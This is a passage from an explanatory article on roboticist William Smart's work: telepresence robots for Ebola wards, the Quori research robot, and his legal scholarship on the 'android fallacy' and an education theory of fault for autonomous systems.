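The participants in all of these studies only imagined having a robot in their home. In the last three studies, each person rated both operators, which may have hinted at what the researchers were comparing. The first study avoided that problem and still found a clear effect. An engineer who tests a home robot with one kind of operator should therefore not assume that people will accept it with another.

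### Robots for an Ebola ward

During the West African Ebola epidemic, Smart's group also began a project on remotely operated robots for treating patients, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Robohub's *Baxter goes to Oregon, to help bring robots to the frontlines* (2015) reports that the group borrowed a Baxter robot for the project at the end of January 2015. The Personal Robotics Group also built a mock treatment unit modelled on those of the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières. It had two cots, medical supplies, overhead cameras and a laser rangefinder.

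Smart explains the problem in Oregon State University's *Robots without borders*. Putting on protective clothing takes a worker about an hour, and so does taking it off. The heat limits useful work in between to 40 to 50 minutes. Patients need food, water and cleaning to survive, and workers have too little time to provide them. Smart therefore wanted simple machines that would "free up people to do the medical care", such as a table that carries lunch from bed to bed. Saving ten minutes of fetching and carrying would free a fifth to a quarter of the worker's time inside. The machine would have to work straight out of the box, and either survive being dipped in disinfectant or be cheap enough to burn.

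In *Seeing is Comforting* (2016), Kraft and Smart tested how patients might react. In a simulated unit, volunteers trusted the robot's operator more when they could see the operator. The group also measured heart rate and sweating, and Smart says the volunteers tended to be calmer too. He recommends a window in the treatment unit so that patients can see who is in control, and expects calmer patients to do better medically. The window is cheap and seems sensible, but the medical benefit is a guess, since the volunteers were only pretending to be ill.

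The work continued with a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Smart's undated slides, *Robotics to Improve Patient Care for Highly Infectious Diseases*, report a second-year study that compared whether people followed medical staff's instructions to drink when the staff were in the room and when they appeared through a robot. The study found no strong difference, but the team also found flaws in its design and planned a new experiment, so the result is poor evidence that a robot works as well as a person at the bedside. The project also tried to make the robots' travel times more predictable. Because staff have so little time, a delivery that always takes three minutes may be more useful than one that usually takes two but occasionally takes ten.

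### ROS, the robotics programme and Quori

Most of this work relied on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software for writing robot programs. ROS lets separate programs, such as one that reads a camera and one that moves an arm, exchange messages in standard formats, so a laboratory can reuse other people's work. Willow Garage built Evans's interface on ROS's 3D display tool. Smart was an early contributor to ROS but not its creator. According to O'Reilly's *William Smart*, he used it from the beginning and took part in some of the early planning workshops. He later wrote *Programming Robots with ROS* (2015) with Morgan Quigley and Brian Gerkey, two of its developers. Oregon State University's Open Source Lab, which served an estimated 100,000 users, took over as the main host of ROS in late 2013.

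Several people also worked together to build the robotics programme at Oregon State. Kagan Tumer, who came from NASA in 2006, led the search for its first robotics professor, Jonathan Hurst, who arrived in 2008. Smart and Grimm joined in 2012, and Smart became co-director. The university began offering master's and doctoral degrees in robotics in autumn 2014, with 17 students. Smart also helped set up the university's robotics institute, where he wanted policy to count as much as research and teaching.

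Smart's largest recent project is Quori 2.0, a robot for other laboratories to use. The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU's Bill Smart is Building a More Social Robot, Deploying them Nationwide* describes it as a wheeled humanoid that can move sideways and has a screen for a face. Smart leads the $5 million project, which the National Science Foundation funds. The University of Pennsylvania and two companies, Semio and OLogic, share the design and construction, and Semio's Ross Mead manages the design team. Doug Dooley, a former Pixar animator, is helping with the robot's movements and expressions.

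Quori is meant for studying questions like those raised by Lewis's accidental double take. A researcher could program a glance and test, for example, whether people are less likely to drop an object if the robot makes eye contact while handing it over. Laboratories with the same robot could also repeat each other's experiments. The first prototype appeared at a conference in Melbourne in March 2025. The team planned to release 50 robots to researchers from March 2026, and Smart expected no trouble selling them.

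## How Smart came to write about robots and the law

Smart began working on robots and the law in his last year in St. Louis. Froomkin (2012), in *We Robot News 3/21/12*, announced that Smart and Neil Richards would speak at the first We Robot, a conference on robots, law and policy at the University of Miami. Michael Froomkin, a law professor there, had founded the conference with two other law professors, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr. Richards taught law at Washington University and had written about privacy and the internet.

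Smart does not seem to have explained publicly why he took up the subject. In their papers, he and Richards give the practical reason that people who do not build robots will write the laws about them, and that those laws will depend on what the lawmakers think a robot is.

The journalist Wendy Grossman reports in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun* that Froomkin opened the conference by arguing that lawyers had started on the internet too late but might still be early enough with robots. Smart told the audience that robots would always be tools, however sophisticated they became, and that he was wary of thinking of one as anything but "a really, really fancy hammer".

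### The case for treating robots as tools

*How should the law think about robots?* circulated as a draft in 2013 and became the opening chapter of the book *Robot Law* (Richards and Smart, 2016). Richards and Smart define a robot as a constructed system that displays both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. Physical agency means that it can act on the world around it, which rules out a program on a tablet. "My iPad can't stab me in my bed," Smart said in Miami. Mental agency means that it appears to choose what to do, which rules out an electric drill. A vacuum cleaner that steers itself around the furniture and a self-driving car both count as robots.

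The word "displays" means that a machine can meet this definition without having a mind, as long as it looks as if it makes decisions. That is consistent with calling robots tools, though it is a little awkward that Richards and Smart identify robots by the same appearance they later warn lawyers about.

Next they discuss the metaphors courts use for new technology. Courts usually compare a new technology to something the law already covers, and the choice of comparison can decide the case. Their main example from the law of technology is wiretapping, according to Herbert Burkert's 2014 review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court thought of a search as a physical intrusion. The agents had tapped telephone lines without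 entering anyone's property, so the court held that they had not searched anything. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), which also involved the government listening to telephone calls, the court asked instead whether the speaker could reasonably expect privacy. It held that agents who recorded a man in a telephone booth should have had a warrant.

Robots raise the same kind of problem. In a hypothetical case from around the time of the conference, Grossman describes police programming someone's robot butler to ask an incriminating question and pass on the answer. If the butler is property, the police have tampered with the owner's belongings, which sounds like a search. If it is more like a person, they have recruited an informant, and American law gives people very little protection against a friend who informs on them. So the owner could lose a right because a judge found it natural to think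 of the robot as a companion.

Richards and Smart want the law to completely reject what they call the android fallacy, the mistake of treating robots as if they were people, especially when the robots look human. Roboticists encourage this mistake themselves. In a passage from the draft quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart complain that even in laboratories people call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles.

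The mistake is easy to make because a robot's behaviour can look capricious. A robot's sensors pick up differences that people miss, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the light. Suppose a robot turns left at a doorway in the morning and right in the afternoon, running the same program, because the sunlight has moved and its camera has produced different numbers. To an onlooker who hasn't noticed the change in the light, the robot seems to have changed its mind. The more a robot does by itself, the harder it is for people to connect what they told it to do with what it did.

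Determinism alone is a weak argument against treating robots as people, because a deterministic machine can still be impossible to predict in practice, and some philosophers think people are deterministic too. A better argument is that treating robots as people can shift responsibility away from their designers. Burkert explains that the more willing people are to credit a humanlike robot with free will, the less responsibility they assign to its designers. People who see a robot as a tool, like a hammer, have to look for a person at fault, because a tool can't be.

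Burkert also points out that the draft contains little law. It mentions Nevada's 2011 rules for self-driving cars but does not even list the legal problems that robots might cause. He admires this, because Richards and Smart stopped to examine the metaphors before anyone had settled on one.

### Replies to the android fallacy

Calo, who teaches at the University of Washington, has argued that people experience robots as social actors more than they did any earlier technology. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots. Smart had seen a milder version of this reaction when guests used baby talk with Lewis. If people reliably react this way, the law may have to take the reaction into account even if it is based on a mistake.

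Froomkin later described what such a law might look like. In *On Robot & AI Personhood*, Froomkin (2022) quotes with approval the chapter's statement that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools". But he thinks there could be good grounds for banning some kinds of cruelty to lifelike robots if evidence showed that people who abuse them become more likely to abuse people or animals. He takes this idea from Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT. The law would treat a humanoid robot differently from a power drill, although Richards and Smart deny that a robot's human shape makes any meaningful difference. Its purpose would be to protect people, so nobody would have to believe that the robot suffers. This seems a fair exception to Richards and Smart's rule. They are right that a lawyer can't learn what is going on inside a robot from its face, but the face may help the lawyer predict how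 people will behave around it.

Comparing a robot to a hammer can also mislead a judge. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) discusses cases in which courts had to decide whether a robot was "animate" under an import tariff, or whether a salvage team "possesses" a wreck it has visited only with an unmanned submarine. Judges also used "robot" as an insult for someone who follows orders without thinking. Goding and Tranter (2023), in *The Robot and Human Futures*, summarise Calo as finding that judges in these cases pictured robots as mechanical, predictable, programmable machines. A judge who thinks of robots this way is unlikely to commit the android fallacy, but may assume that the maker knew what the robot was going to do.

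Goding and Tranter object that the law's human-centred thinking goes deeper than the android fallacy. They argue that legal scholars have inherited three habits from science fiction: worrying about the future of humanity, picturing each robot as a single object with a body, and keeping robots and people strictly apart. A scholar can avoid treating robots as people and still have all three habits. Much automation has no single body, however, and people increasingly act together with it, so it can be hard to say where the person stops and the machine starts. The objection applies to Richards and Smart's definition, which excludes software without a body. Their reason was that a machine that moves can injure people directly. But a program that gives ruinous financial advice also does harm and raises much the same question of who should pay.

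The android fallacy has received the most attention in the debate over whether robots should be legal persons, able to own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. Hundreds of experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they assumed that a robot with legal status modelled on a natural person's would acquire human rights. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, credits Richards and Smart with the term "android fallacy" and suggests that the experts' assumption may be an example of it.

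Chesterman returned to the subject in a chapter of Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024). *I, Robot?* separates two reasons for making something a legal person. The law might do it because it is useful, as with companies, or because the thing deserves it, as with human beings. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make robots legal persons, but that neither reason is good enough for doing so today.

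Only the argument that robots deserve personhood depends on their being like people. A company can be sued even though nobody thinks it has feelings, so the android fallacy doesn't answer someone who wants robots to be legal persons purely for convenience. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, answers that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, and the car owns nothing. Richards and Smart also worried about letting designers escape responsibility, and this is the strongest part of their case. Chesterman leaves room for a different answer if machines come to far surpass people.

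### What lawyers and roboticists don't know about each other

The chapter was written for lawyers. In September 2014, Smart and Richards presented the argument to engineers at a robotics workshop, in *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)* (Smart and Richards, 2015). They ask engineers to choose their metaphors carefully when they talk to lawmakers, explain what it means to "think like a lawyer", and show how different descriptions of the same system could lead to radically different laws. An engineer who tells a legislator that a robot "decided" to stop probably means that a number crossed a threshold, but the legislator may take it to mean that the robot exercised judgment.

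Smart stayed involved in We Robot. Its 2014 committee page lists him on the programme committee, and at the 2016 meeting he presented privacy research with Matthew Rueben and gave a talk of his own. The talk's abstract, *William D. Smart on 'What do We Really Know About Robots and the Law?'*, describes a survey of people who attended in 2013. They identified themselves as roboticists, legal scholars, policy scholars or "other" and answered questions on the basics of robotics and some of the related law. Smart concluded that legal scholars know less than they should about real robots, that roboticists know less than they should about how the law works, and that everyone knows less than they think. He hoped that people who caricatured each other's fields could at least get them 80% right. The abstract gives no scores. People who choose to attend a conference on robots and law probably know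 more about the subject than most of their colleagues, so ignorance elsewhere may well be worse.

Smart and Cindy Grimm also taught the lawyers directly. Grossman (2025), in *Catoptromancy*, calls their demonstrations of what robots can't do a mainstay of the conference. In 2016 Smart arranged audience members into a human robot to show why building one is hard, and in 2018 he and Grimm explained why sensors never capture what people think they do. Jason Millar and AJung Moon took over the exercise in 2025, with one volunteer playing the brain and five playing sensors as the group tried to find a purple shirt. The sensors could report only what was within reach of their fingertips. A real colour sensor would have sent the brain a stream of numbers, not the word "purple".

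The same concern makes Smart impatient with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order. In Plutopia News Network's *Cindy Grimm and Bill Smart*, Smart calls the laws a plot device that looks reasonable for five seconds and falls apart after ten. Grimm gives the example of a robot that always gets out of people's way, which may be wrong if the robot is carrying something urgent. A rule in ordinary English leaves the engineer to decide what "harm" or "out of the way" means for a particular machine.

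### The education theory of fault

If a robot is a tool and some person has to answer for it, there is still the legal question of which person. Smart worked on this question with Grimm and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who had also taken part in the first We Robot. They presented their idea at the conference in 2017, published a short paper on it in 2018, and published the full version as *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021).

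Under the American law of negligence, people are at fault if they fail to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. This is a problem when nobody could have foreseen what a machine would do. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The robot presumably did not detect her hair as an obstacle, and its designers may never have thought about people who sleep on floor mats. In 2016, a driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that, as the authors describe it, the sensor system misidentified as a cloud. The developers could perhaps have tested for that case, but they could not have listed every case like it.

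Smart and colleagues trace the unpredictability to two causes. The first is mathematical complexity. A thermostat's behaviour fits a model with about three parameters, so a small turn of the dial has a small, predictable effect. A modern neural network has millions, and nobody can be sure what a small change in its input will do without trying it. The second is that a robot's categories only roughly match human ones. A program meant to detect a person in a red shirt may actually detect any red blob of a certain size, including an apple close to the camera.

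Developers therefore can't fully control what the robot does, but they can control how thoroughly they test it and what they tell other people about its limits. The paper proposes looking for fault there. It divides the people involved into developers, who make the underlying technology; procurers, who build it into a product for a particular use; and end-users. It then names four ways these people can fail.

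A syntactic failure happens when a robot misidentifies something because of how its sensors work, and the developer has not warned the procurer that it could. For example, a white ball under a red light may look the same to a camera as a red ball under a white one. A semantic failure happens when someone translates a human intention badly into software. A guard told to "patrol the warehouse" knows without being told to ignore a passer-by outside the window and not to question the same employee twice, but a robot needs a rule for each.

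A testing failure is a missing or badly run test. Suppose a developer tests the patrol robot only on moonless Friday nights, when few people are about. Moonlight changes the colours in the image, and software tested with only one person at a time may fail with a group. A warning failure happens when users don't learn about a danger they could have avoided. Drivers may think that a car with adaptive cruise control "knows" when to slow down, but it only measures the distance to whatever is in front.

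The corresponding duties run in both directions between developer and procurer:

| Who must tell | Whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Procurer | How the sensors can misidentify things |
| Procurer | Developer | What the system must do, in which conditions, in terms the sensors can measure |
| Developer | Procurer | How the software translates those requirements, and where the translation may fail |
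| Procurer | End-user | Where the product is safe to use, and which dangers the user can avoid |

In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, a developer sells a "face detector" that works like the one on Lewis. It detects skin-coloured patches between 1.22 and 2.13 metres from the floor. A company buys it for a hospital delivery cart and programs the cart to slow down whenever it detects a face nearby. The company takes the word "face" literally, so it tells the hospital that the cart slows down for people. One day the cart approaches a child whose face is 1.1 metres from the floor. The software doesn't detect the face, and the cart hits the child at full speed.

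The developer may have an excellent test report. If the software found 990 faces in 1,000 pictures of standing adults, its success rate really was 99%, but the rate for children of this height is zero. The semantic failure is in the word "face", which meant one thing to the company and another in the code. There is a testing failure too, because nobody tried the cart with a child. If the developer never disclosed the height limits, much of the fault lies there. If the limits were in the documentation and the company ignored them, the fault moves to the company, which also failed to warn the hospital. (Had the cart missed an adult because coloured lighting pushed the person's skin outside the expected range, that would have been a syntactic failure.)

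If the company had warned the hospital to keep the cart away from children, the warning might not have helped, because children visit hospitals and a porter can't clear every corridor. Smart and his colleagues say that if users can't reasonably follow a warning, the procurer must make the product safe without it or not release it. They apply this to self-driving cars that rely on an inattentive driver to take over in an emergency. This requirement matters because the theory is mostly about people who deal with each other, and the child in the corridor neither bought the cart nor read its manual.

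The theory has a harder problem with accidents nobody could have foreseen. If everyone tested properly and passed on what they knew, nobody is at fault, and the injured person bears the loss. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would pay regardless of fault. The legal scholar David Vladeck favours this for self-driving cars, partly because manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices and partly because it avoids an expensive search for someone to blame. Smart and his colleagues find these arguments compelling in some settings. They offer their theory for courts and lawmakers who prefer to base liability on fault, and it could also help divide the cost among several companies.

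They call the theory a provocation and admit that it needs much more work. A court would have to know which tests matter most and how much testing is enough. Developers usually run automated software tests on a computer, but a robot's software depends on sensor readings, and readings recorded in one building may not represent those in another. Until someone answers these questions, two experts could look at the same tests and disagree about whether the developer had been careless. Even so, the theory gives them something definite to argue about, such as whether anyone tested the cart with a child.

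Scholars have cited the chapter by Richards and Smart 68 times, according to Scopus, a database of academic publications. There is no clear sign that any court or legislature has relied on the chapter or on the education theory. Smart does not appear to have made a public statement about robot law or AI policy in 2025 or 2026, when he was talking to the press about the robot Quori.
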